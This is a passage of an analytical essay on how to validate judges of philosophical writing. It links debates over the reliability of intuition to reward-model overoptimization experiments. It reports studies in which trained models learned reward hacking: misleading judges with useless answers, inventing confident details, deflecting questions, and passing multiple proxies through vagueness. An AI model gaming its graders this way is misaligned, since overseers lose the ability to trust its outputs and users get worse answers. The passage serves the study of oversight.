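- It doesn't come from any other source that needs calibrating. This rules out the intuitions of experts.
- It doesn't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because there is no point in giving a test that everyone will pass.

Philosophers could check their intuitions about a subject only against a finished theory of it, accepted for virtues like simplicity and fertility. But someone with a finished theory of free will could get the answers from it and would not need intuitions. Philosophers could therefore calibrate intuition only once they no longer needed it, and Cummins concludes that they should put no faith in it until then. Cummins also suspects that intuitions come from tacit theories that are probably inaccurate, which would explain why each side in a dispute can always dismiss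 the other's intuitions as the product of a bad theory.

The argument also applies to a judge of essays on free will. If the developer had a complete key showing which essays are good, they could train on the key and drop the judge.

The history is more complicated than Cummins suggests. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that people had checked the telescope against towers on earth but not against craters on the moon. Opponents such as Martin Horky could reply that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky. A developer who has checked a judge on ordinary essays faces the same objection when training produces essays unlike any of those.

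### Perception has no wholly independent check either

Many philosophers reply that Cummins's argument, if sound, would count against eyesight as much as intuition. Its first premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that people may believe a source only if they have independent justification for thinking it reliable. If intuition needs a second source to show that it is reliable, the second needs a third, and so on. Either nobody can complete this series, in which case eyesight fails the requirement too, or people can have justified beliefs without completing it, in which case the premise is false. The premise is also hard to defend without relying on intuitions about what counts as justification.

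Irikefe makes the same point with an eye test. An ophthalmologist compares what the patient reads with what is printed on the chart, and knows what is printed there by looking. People also used their eyes to determine the heights of Galileo's towers. Both are good tests even though neither meets Cummins's third condition.

William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston held that nobody can show that a basic source such as perception or memory is reliable without at some point using beliefs that come from that source. The simplest attempt is a track-record argument, in which someone collects many past beliefs based on perception, counts how many were true, and generalizes. But that person has to rely on perception to check whether the beliefs were true. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*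 reports that Alston thought such arguments could justify their conclusions but was uneasy about them, and it argues that accepting them has worse consequences than Alston believed. One reason for unease is that even a terrible judge would find its old grades nearly always right if it checked them by grading the same essays again.

According to Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, Ernest Sosa holds that philosophers may trust their intuitions just as people rightly trusted their eyes for most of history, without knowing how vision works and despite knowing that it sometimes misled them. Talbot rejects the comparison because people know when their senses are likely to fail, for example when they are exhausted or drugged. Nobody can list similar conditions for philosophical intuitions, whose errors occur in every branch of philosophy and without obvious warning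 signs.

Alvin Goldman's *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (2002) defends intuition by narrowing what it is evidence of. Goldman requires a basic source of evidence to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to have proved that it is. He argues that intuitions can most plausibly meet this requirement as evidence about the thinker's own concepts. The intuition about the hypnotized man would be evidence of what that thinker means by "free". This makes the reliability of intuitions easier to accept, but many philosophers want to learn about more than concepts. Hilary Kornblith, whom Talbot quotes, is interested in what knowledge itself is, not in our concept of it.

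The comparison with perception defeats Cummins's general premise, but it gives the developer little support. Alston counts a source as reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in the kinds of situations people normally encounter, and he explicitly excludes artificially contrived ones. Magic tricks, unlike ordinary landscapes, are arranged to fool the eye, and people with excellent eyesight fall for them. An essay chosen from thousands because a judge liked it most is more like a magic trick than a landscape, even if nobody meant to deceive the judge.

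Perception also gets feedback that philosophical judgment lacks. Someone who misjudges a step falls down the stairs. Irikefe quotes Avner Baz's remark that the worst that can happen to someone who misjudges a philosophical story is "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". A model trained on a panel's grades gets the same kind of feedback. Irikefe answers that everyday feedback can make people less accurate too, and cites a survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 Americans two photographs of presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photograph of Trump's half-empty inauguration, compared with 3% of non-voters. This is a fair answer to Baz, but it gives developers another reason to worry, because it suggests that rewarding people for agreeing with their side can distort even a simple visual judgment.

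### Calibrating on part of the subject

Cummins assumes that a useful answer key would have to cover the disputed questions themselves, but Talbot thinks this overlooks an easier test. Psychologists can study intuitions about ordinary objects and behavior, where they know the right answers, and learn which kinds of information intuition picks up and which it misses. Philosophers can then ask whether answering a given philosophical question requires the kinds that intuition picks up.

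Talbot's example is moral luck. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, but only one hits a child. Most people blame that driver more, which seems to show that people can deserve blame for things outside their control. But people have a hindsight bias, which makes them think that whatever happened was predictable all along. They may be blaming the driver who hit the child for ignoring a danger that they assume was obvious. Psychologists can measure this bias in judgments about ordinary events, and if it explains why people blame that driver more, their judgment is poor evidence about moral luck.

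Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, call this approach extrapolative calibration. It needs some cases where the instrument is known to be right and a theory of how the instrument works that explains why it should also be right elsewhere. They conclude that philosophers don't yet have both. Everyday intuitions are known to be right in some cases, but no theory explains why they should also be right in philosophy. There are theories that would explain this for expert intuitions and especially forceful intuitions, but no cases where those intuitions are known to be right.

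Irikefe believes the missing theory exists. On this theory, people decide whether a character in a philosopher's story knows something with the same ability they use to decide whether a colleague does. They should therefore be fairly reliable about "mundane" stories, which could easily happen as the world is now. In one such story, a man phones a hospital, hears that a Mary Jones is a patient there, and concludes that his wife is in the hospital. He is right, but she is in a different hospital, and the patient he heard about only shares her name. Irikefe reports that when Machery and colleagues asked people in 23 countries and 17 languages whether the man knows that his wife is in the hospital, between roughly 70% and 90% said no, as most philosophers do. A well-known 2001 study had found cultural differences with a similar story, but later studies failed to reproduce them.

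These results show that the judgment is stable, which removes one reason for distrusting it. The judgment could still be wrong, since an error that people everywhere make would give the same figures. The theory also excludes a lot of philosophy. By Irikefe's standard, a story in which a person splits in two like an amoeba is not mundane. Neither is one in which neuroscientists secretly steer someone's every decision, a kind of story that philosophers of free will often argue about.

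### Sources whose errors come to light

In 2007 Jonathan Weinberg proposed a different test, which doesn't require anyone to certify a source in advance. According to Perrin's *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, Weinberg calls a source "hopeful" if people can find and correct its mistakes, and more hopeful the better they can do so. Weinberg gives four marks of a hopeful source. The third column below applies them to a model that grades essays.

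| Mark | Eyesight | A model grading free-will essays |
|---|---|---|
| External corroboration | Touch, and predictions that come true | Available for an argument's logic, but not for the overall grade |
| Internal coherence | Different people usually see the same thing | Easy to measure by regrading and by adding judges |
| Detectable margins | People notice darkness and fog | Doubtful, since a nine for a bizarre essay looks like any other nine |
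| Theoretical illumination | Scientists understand much of how vision works | Developers can explain only part of how the model reaches a grade |

Weinberg argues that intuition, as philosophers use it, does badly on all four. For instance, philosophers have no standard way to report how tentative an intuition is, and there may be nothing outside philosophy to check it against. Intuitions in mathematics and logic do much better, because mathematicians and logicians regularly cross-check them.

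Perrin objects that perception also fails the hopefulness test, because a color-blind person and a person with normal vision disagree about the color of a fire engine, people confirm predictions by looking, and everyone relied on their eyes before there was a science of vision. *Some hope for intuitions* (2010) argues that a source can provide evidence without being hopeful. These are good objections to requiring hopefulness of every source of evidence, but they are weaker if hopefulness is a matter of degree, as Weinberg's definition allows. The fire engine example even supports Weinberg, because a simple test identifies the color-blind person and a theory of the retina explains the mistake.

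A developer could use hopefulness to sort errors as well as sources. If a judge overlooks an essay's shift between two meanings of "could have done otherwise", another reader can point to the two sentences, and the judge can look again. The same goes for a misquotation or a missing premise. An error in weighing, such as giving a theory too much credit for fitting common sense, is much harder to expose because there is no sentence to point to. A panel of judges could be hopeful about the first sort of error and close to hopeless about the second. Optimization would then tend to remove the faults that judges can trace and leave the rest. Weinberg argues in *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy* that philosophers can't adequately detect their own biases from the armchair and need some of the methods of science. For example, an experiment can reveal that the order of the cases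 is swaying a philosopher's verdicts.

### When agreement makes a claim likelier

Sosa also appeals to coherence to answer the circularity problem. A person's beliefs about the world and about their own senses support each other, and this mutual support is supposed to justify them all. *Circularity and Stability* objects that this can't evaluate the sources of those beliefs from outside, without already assuming that the sources are reliable. Still, when stories fit together, that is clearly some reason to trust them. If several strangers separately report the same license plate, the police will believe them, even if each had only a poor view.

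The license plate example works because the witnesses are independent and each is at least slightly reliable. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each of ten judges endorses true claims 60% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. One endorsement multiplies the claim's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises its probability to 60%. If all ten judges endorse the claim, the probability depends on how they came to agree.

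| Source of the ten endorsements | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Ten independent judges | 98% |
| The same, but with a 1% chance that all ten copied one judge | 74% |
| The same, but with a 20% chance that all ten copied one judge | 61% |
| Ten judges who certainly copied one judge | 60% |
| Ten independent judges who only guess | 50% |

A 1% suspicion of copying does so much damage because ten weak judges would almost never all agree if they judged independently. They would all endorse a true claim only 0.6% of the time, whereas ten copies of one judge would do so 60% of the time. Seeing all ten agree therefore raises the suspicion of copying from 1% to about 62%. Language models can "copy" in this sense just by learning from the same textbooks.

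The last row illustrates Erik Olsson's point in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement among witnesses cannot create credibility if none of them has any individually. Some earlier philosophers had hoped it could. If a judge is as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by one, so any number of independent endorsements leaves the odds unchanged.

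Coherence usually means more than repeating a single claim. The parts of a theory can support each other, and philosophers often treat this as a reason to believe the whole. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann tested this idea in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Adapted to essays, their setup has a theory made up of three claims, each endorsed by a different judge. A judge endorses a true claim with probability p and a false one with the smaller probability q, and the endorsement depends on nothing else. If i of the claims are false, the chance of getting all three endorsements is p^(3−i) × q^i. Write x for q/p and a_i for the probability, before anyone has reported, that exactly i of the claims are false. Bayes' theorem then gives

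P(all three true, given the endorsements) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Two invented theories, for example, might start out equally likely to be entirely true. A common measure of coherence divides the probability that all of a theory's claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

| | Tight theory | Loose theory |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true (a₀) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one false (a₁) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
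| Exactly two false (a₂) | 0 | 0.8 |
| All three false (a₃) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability all true after endorsements, good judges (x = 0.1) | 77% | 85% |
| Probability all true after endorsements, poor judges (x = 0.5) | 31% | 29% |

The tight theory is more coherent than the loose one because its claims tend to stand or fall together. It also ends up slightly more likely to be true when the judges are poor, but the loose theory ends up more likely to be true when they are good. Good judges rarely endorse even one false claim and almost never endorse two, so the main risk is that a theory they endorse has exactly one false claim, and this is three times as likely for the tight theory. The order switches at x = 1/3.

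Bovens and Hartmann prove that no measure of coherence can avoid this kind of problem. Whichever measure is used, a more coherent set of claims will sometimes be less likely to be true, even if both sets started out equally probable and the witnesses are equally reliable. Olsson reaches a similar result for witnesses who are either wholly reliable or merely guessing, when nobody knows which. Both results assume independent witnesses who are each somewhat reliable, the conditions in which coherence ought to help most, and no theorem shows that coherence works in worse conditions.

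Coherence has some value as evidence. A theory that contradicts itself can't be entirely true, and a claim becomes more likely when independent, partly reliable judges report it. But the coherence of a single essay is weaker evidence than either theorem allows for, because one author chose all the claims, partly for how well they fit together. A model that earns higher grades for coherent essays can become very good at choosing claims that fit together without learning anything about free will.

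### Generations of AI philosophers

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on philosophical competence, and developers modify the AIs to improve it. Once the AIs are better than most philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage, the graders are meant to reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views. Developers could also train several different AIs to do the grading and trust the answers they converge on.

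The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog says it is easier to see that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at Parfit's level. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader replied that this is "not at all obvious". Another, commenting on a different proposal, asked how anyone should decide which philosophical answers to label right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that recognizing good philosophy might stop being easier than producing it at some level of competence, but thinks an abrupt stop would be a bit surprising. If that did happen, graders might not notice and keep giving higher grades to work they could no longer assess.

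Cummins would object that every rung of the ladder is one uncalibrated instrument checking another, but the eye test shows that this objection can't be decisive. Weinberg's question about whether errors come to light is more useful. If a new AI notices an ambiguity that its graders had missed for years, it can show them the two meanings, and they can see the mistake for themselves. The ladder can correct errors of that kind as it rises, but it has no comparable way to correct errors in weighing considerations, which can build up.

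Suppose the graders sincerely try to reward skill but find arguments for their own side slightly more skillful, so the odds that an AI holds the majority view rise by 20% each generation. If 55% of the original graders are utilitarians and the rest are Kantians, 88% of the AIs will be utilitarians after ten generations, and if the original shares are swapped, 88% will be Kantians. The numbers are invented, but any small, steady bias of this kind would enlarge the original majority. Ten ladders that all start from the same graders would agree with each other, but mostly because of the views those graders held.

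This suggests a better test than just training several systems. A developer could start some ladders with mostly Kantian graders and others with mostly utilitarian ones. If they all reached the same conclusions, the initial lean couldn't explain it, although shared training text still could. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using several quite different methods and trusting the answers they share. One of these methods is Carl Shulman's plan to select ways of reasoning by their success on checkable questions. Agreement between methods is better evidence than agreement between models if the methods would go wrong for different reasons.

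Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that growing competence may lead philosophers in different directions, with the ideal Kantian philosopher neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. One of the post's two replies is that a certain level of competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, so a certain level of competence in philosophy may let them see which moral theories are true. This analogy is weak because biologists also had fossils and, later, DNA. Even the most brilliant biologist would have had trouble settling the matter just by grading other biologists' essays.

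The other reply is that people already have substantive philosophical knowledge that pure logical skill can't explain, such as that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism is not the right moval view. The first example doesn't help much, because a good logician could notice a standard objection to logical positivism, which is that its central principle, that meaningful statements must be verifiable or true by definition, seems to be neither. The second example is stronger. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, so it implies that in a world of people in agony, we should add more people in slightly milder agony. This is logically consistent, yet nearly everyone rejects it. So competent philosophers sometimes agree for reasons that go beyond consistency. As part of their dispute, Kantians and utilitarians would need to settle whether such agreement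 comes from detecting a truth or sharing a sentiment.

If the ladders reach different answers, the developer can't tell whether one of them has gone wrong, whether they all need more steps, or whether there was nothing to converge on. Trusting only the answers they share avoids this problem, but those answers may include everything the systems absorbed from the same books and leave out the disputed questions the developer wanted help with.

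### What "correct" could mean

How much this matters depends on what makes a philosophical answer correct. On a realist view, the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Bentham's Bulldog's examples are whether God exists and which theory of time is true. On this view true quality exists, and decoupling keeps its ordinary meaning, which is that further optimization has stopped improving true quality. But the standard is hidden. Even if every philosopher agreed after a thousand years of careful thought, they could all be wrong, so no procedure for consulting people would amount to a gold reward.

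In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, uses a more accessible standard, which is what humans would endorse on reflection. He calls philosophy that meets this standard "human-like." On his account, philosophy is largely a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and there may be no objectively correct way to do it. For example, our existing moral practices might not determine whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People could still care a great deal about having the question settled by their own way of reasoning rather than an alien one.

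If a correct answer is one that people would endorse on reflection, developers could in principle measure the true quality that a proxy is meant to track. They could give people a free-will essay, the best objections to it and a few months to think, and then ask whether they accept its argument. Bentham's Bulldog says that AI would find such truths more easily, because what people would care about under other conditions is verifiable. Developers can only partly verify this, however. They can observe what people conclude after actual reflection, but not what people would conclude if they had unlimited time and knew every relevant fact. At several months per essay, they could also check very few of the essays a training run produces.

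The result of reflection may also depend on the path it takes. Carlsmith describes an AI that can foresee that a person's answer will depend on how it explains the question. Different people might also reflect differently and reach different views, and the developer would then have to say whose reflection counts. The developer could handle this by having groups reflect separately, with different readings in different orders, and recording the share of groups that endorse an essay's argument. If 70% of the groups endorse the arguments of essays that score six, but only 50% endorse those of essays that score nine, the score no longer tracks reflective endorsement. The reflection has to run without help from the model under test, because a model trained to persuade judges could also persuade the groups, which would move the standard toward the score.

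Carlsmith notes that philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets the kind of empirical feedback that forecasting does. Researchers can observe where philosophers reach consensus, but not whether the consensus is right. Someone who believes that correctness just is reflective endorsement might deny that there is a further question of whether a consensus is right, at least if it would survive any amount of reflection. But whether correctness is reflective endorsement is itself a conceptual question, as Bentham's Bulldog observes about morality. The answer could also differ from topic to topic.

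For some questions, there may be no fact at all, not even about what people would endorse. Carlsmith's example is whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, and he suggests that less is usually at stake in such cases. If free will is like this, a score has no true answer to decouple from, and the developer needs another definition of decoupling. The developer could define it using the features of an essay that are still matters of fact, such as whether the argument is valid and whether it describes its opponents' views accurately. Or the developer could count a score as decoupled if it rises while the essays get worse by every standard that serious philosophers use. Suppose early essays state the best objection and answer it, while later ones mention it elegantly but don't answer it. Kantians and utilitarians would both call that a decline, so a rising score would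 count as decoupled even if nothing determined which side's best essay was better. If the later essays were instead better by Kantian standards and worse by utilitarian ones, this second definition would not settle whether the score had decoupled.

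## Experiments that compare several proxies with a hidden standard

A developer can't learn from these arguments how often a second proxy would expose the failure of the first. Researchers can measure this where they have a standard they can hide. They choose a gold measure as the hidden standard, train several proxies, and optimize a model against one of them while recording how the others score its answers. They then score the same answers with the gold measure and check whether someone who saw only the proxy scores would have noticed when quality stopped rising.

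If the gold score falls and another proxy's score falls with it, that proxy would have worked as an alarm. If the gold score falls while every proxy's score rises, the proxies share the error. If the gold score keeps rising while another proxy's score falls, a developer who trusted that proxy would have stopped a run that was still improving. Most of the experiments below were designed to test a repair for overoptimization, but their results also show how an alarm would have performed.

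### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest repair is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the hidden standard. The main experiments used five 44-million-parameter proxies, trained on the same comparisons and differing only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for the variance among the five.

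With noisy labels and up to 12,500 candidates per question, selecting by the average still led to overoptimization, while the other two rules avoided it. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on distance from the starting model.

The researchers also tracked the variance among the five proxies, a warning sign that would have been available to a developer. When training maximized the average score, the variance grew about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones. When training penalized the variance, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. Much of that difference reflected a real reduction in overoptimization, since these runs also ended with better gold scores. But the penalty did not remove all overoptimization, and the variance would have given a developer much less warning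 of what remained.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and built more diverse ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each language model. On ordinary answers, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the answers grew less and less similar, especially if their pretraining differed, so disagreement would again have given some warning.

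However, it would have missed several faults. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the trained models' answers that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. For a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly half after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. The researchers suggest that reward models can all make the same mistake when answers move far from their training data.

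The choice of hidden standard also affected the result. One of the two evaluators was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, and it showed more overoptimization. A standard trained on the same labels as the proxies can therefore understate overoptimization.

### How often judges share errors

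The models in these ensembles were closely related, so one might expect judges from different companies to do better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine models from seven companies. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

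The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the effective-number formula given earlier. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement still helped identify less reliable verdicts, since the panel's accuracy was 90.9% on unanimous items and 63.1% on the rest.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and at 0.39 on average between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

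Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three tasks of this type, about twice the figure for the models. But the majority's answer was counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out any error that most people make. A panel of philosophers measured against the majority view of philosophers would look independent for the same reason.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Better models will make fewer errors, but they may share more of the errors they still make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of two collections of models, one of 349 and one of 71, and had 20 models match résumés to jobs. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. According to Kohli's summary, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Afrin and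 Shihab also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who connect similarity between models to shared failures of oversight.

A different kind of judge might not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative, using human raters as the standard. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't show which ones were responsible. If the raters disagreed, some of the judges' apparent shared errors may not be errors, and in philosophy this doubt would arise on nearly every question.

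All of these studies measured judges on answers that nobody had optimized. Afrin and Shihab added a search for the highest-scoring of 32 candidate answers. In their audits, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with using a single judge, averaging the panel's scores cut the overstatement of the winning answer's quality by a third for one answer-writing model and by almost half for another, but it narrowed the quality gap between the winner and the best candidate by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

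A second audit used school mathematics problems, where the researchers could check answers exactly. For 37% of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct, but choosing the candidate with the highest average score from a panel of five judges gave a correct answer for only 10%. None of five more elaborate ways of using the judges' scores did reliably better than the average.

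Afrin and Shihab also used the exact check to examine two reward models that might serve as hidden standards. On problems with at least one correct candidate, the two models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. Their rankings correlated positively on these problems but negatively on open-ended prompts. An experimenter who used one of these models as the hidden standard on such prompts could therefore report an improvement that the other would score as a decline. Essays on free will are much more like the open-ended prompts than like school mathematics.

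### When the hidden standard shares the fault

The gold model can also make the same mistake as the proxy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its zero-to-nine scores, then trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

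Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. Models trained against them eventually got close to the maximum score from their judge while their gold scores fell, so the gold scores exposed the failure. Larger judges mostly just delayed the fall in gold scores. Other small judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Models trained against these judges scored highly with both the small judge and the gold judge, even on new prompts.

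Although training had succeeded by those numbers, the researchers read 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to write useless answers that misled judges. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the gold judge, but it used a different scoring method and different prompts.

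Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the small judge that led to the useless answers scored 86, while a larger judge that scored answers directly got 88. The training curve did contain a clue, because gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had discovered an effective strategy. A sudden jump in every score is a reason to read the answers, although a real breakthrough could look the same. Reading works well when the answers are plainly useless, but it would work less well for an essay on free will with a subtle gap in the argument, because a reader could miss the gap for the same reason the judges did.

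### Two proxies with different faults

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison of proxies. Economists use "rent-seeking" for efforts to gain income without producing anything of value, for example by winning favors from a regulator. In the paper, an answer's rent is its proxy score minus its gold score, both in standard deviations.

The researchers worked with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, they built a model to train and a proxy from each of two families, Qwen and Llama, and ran each of the four combinations three times. Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons, labeled by the gold measure. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so the researchers gave it fewer comparisons to make the two equally accurate. Each picked the better of two new answers 79.8% of the time, so overall accuracy can't explain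 any difference in what the models learned from the two proxies.

The gold measure was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, whose scores correlated at 0.925. Judges from a third model family, Gemma, agreed with the gold measure on about 86% of pairs.

To measure how much of a proxy's rise is real, Wang and colleagues define a capture index:

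capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

An index of 0 means the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, an index of 1 means it didn't rise at all, and an index above 1 means it fell. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4.

After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, meaning that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. Gold scores leveled off but did not collapse. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A plateau is harder to detect than a decline, because even a second proxy that tracked the gold score perfectly would only stop rising.

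The researchers then tested the models on two sets of 300 questions. One set asked about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of a made-up "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The other asked ordinary factual questions.

| Model | Proxy used in training | Capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% |
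| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

Training against two equally accurate proxies changed the same models in opposite directions. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics, which strengthened the models' existing habit of offering them. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained against it deflected questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. The Llama model trained this way answered 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%.

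Because the two proxies had different faults, each could have given some warning about the other. In one set of runs, the researchers trained a model against the Qwen proxy and checked any answer that it scored higher than the Llama proxy did by more than a fixed margin. The share of such answers rose from 5% to 8.2% during training. A developer could have noticed this rise, but it is a weak sign of changes as large as those in the table.

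The proxies would have given no signal of another fault. When a user suggested a wrong answer, neither proxy scored a response much lower for adopting it, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training left this fault about as common as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that faults a proxy merely overlooks will persist, while faults it rewards will become more common. If this holds in philosophy, a panel whose members all reward fluent evasion is worse than one whose members all miss misquotations.

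Whether the model and proxy came from the same family had little effect on the capture index. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did, but this bias existed before any optimization. At an equal, modest distance from the starting model, the index for same-family and cross-family pairs differed by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101. The amount of proxy training data mattered far more. When the researchers selected the best of 64 answers, the average index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. These results are compatible with the evidence of Eisenstein and colleagues on shared pretraining, which concerned two judges rather than a judge and the model it trains. A developer may be able to train a model against a judge from the model's own family, but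 two judges with the same pretraining are still poor checks on each other.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model on whichever of the two proxies gave the lower score. An answer then had to satisfy both.

| | Qwen proxy alone | Lower of the two proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma judges prefer the answer to the starting model's | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Gold score (standard deviations) | +1.67 | +1.78 |
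| Capture index | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Average length (tokens) | 424 | 728 |

Combining the proxies made results worse according to the Gemma judges' preferences and slightly better according to the gold score. The combined version was run only twice, so neither difference is reliable. The two standards may disagree because both proxies were trained on the gold models' labels, which could make the proxies' preferences closer to those of the gold models than to those of the Gemma judges. The researchers had two outside standards and could report that they conflict. A developer working with essays on free will might have only one, and would get a clear answer without seeing that it depended on the choice of standard.

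### Proxies for philosophy

No experiment of this kind has yet used philosophical questions, and the existing ones have limited relevance to them. Most of the gold measures were themselves language models, and the main exception was the exact check on school mathematics. Most of the trained models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and training larger ones may expose faults in a judge that these did not. The results are still useful for choosing proxies because they show that a proxy's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will fail, and that judges from different companies don't necessarily make different errors.

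A developer could consider at least four proxies for the quality of a philosophical essay: expert approval, survival of criticism, consistency with the model's answers to related questions, and predictive use. Predictive use is how well the essay's claims help people predict something observable, such as the result of an experiment on decision-making.

| Proxy | How a poor essay on free will could score well |
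|---|---|
| Expert approval | It is fluent and defends a view the experts already hold |
| Survival of criticism | It is too vague to attack, or the critics overlook its flaw |
| Consistency | It makes the same mistake as all the model's related answers |
| Predictive use | It predicts correctly whom people will call free, but people are wrong |

These proxies can fail for different reasons. An essay that flatters the experts may not survive a hostile critic, and a consistent theory may predict badly. But an essay that commits itself to very little could pass the first three, because it gives critics nothing to attack, contradicts nothing, and may strike experts as judicious. Models learned similar habits in the experiments above, where they left numbers out of news summaries and where training on the Llama proxy led models to stop answering. Of the four proxies, only predictive use directly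 penalizes emptiness, and it covers only a small part of philosophy. For example, perfectly predicting whom people will call free would not settle whether anyone is free.

Four criteria may also provide only one or two independent checks if the same language model applies them all. Suppose the model rates the essay in place of an expert, writes the objections, decides whether the essay has answered them, and checks for contradictions. If it tends to miss a shift between two meanings of "could have done otherwise", all of these scores will be too high for an essay that relies on that shift. As with anchors, the criteria are less likely to share errors if different mechanisms apply them. For example, philosophers from rival schools could give the approval ratings, a program could check formal consistency, and researchers could score the predictions against recorded outcomes.

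Developers can partly test this without a gold measure by training a separate model against each proxy and recording how its scores on the other three change. If training on expert approval makes predictions worse, those two proxies have different errors or measure different qualities. In either case, it is worth monitoring one while using the other. If two proxies always rise together, they may still share a fault.

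### What training on a proxy costs

Adding every available proxy to the training score looks like the safest choice, but it uses up the evidence they could have given. Suppose essays vary in quality with a variance of 1, and proxies A and B each add an independent, normally distributed error, also with a variance of 1. A developer generates 1,000 essays and keeps the best one, either by A's score or by the average of A and B. On average, relative to a typical essay, the results are:

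| | Chosen by A | Chosen by the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
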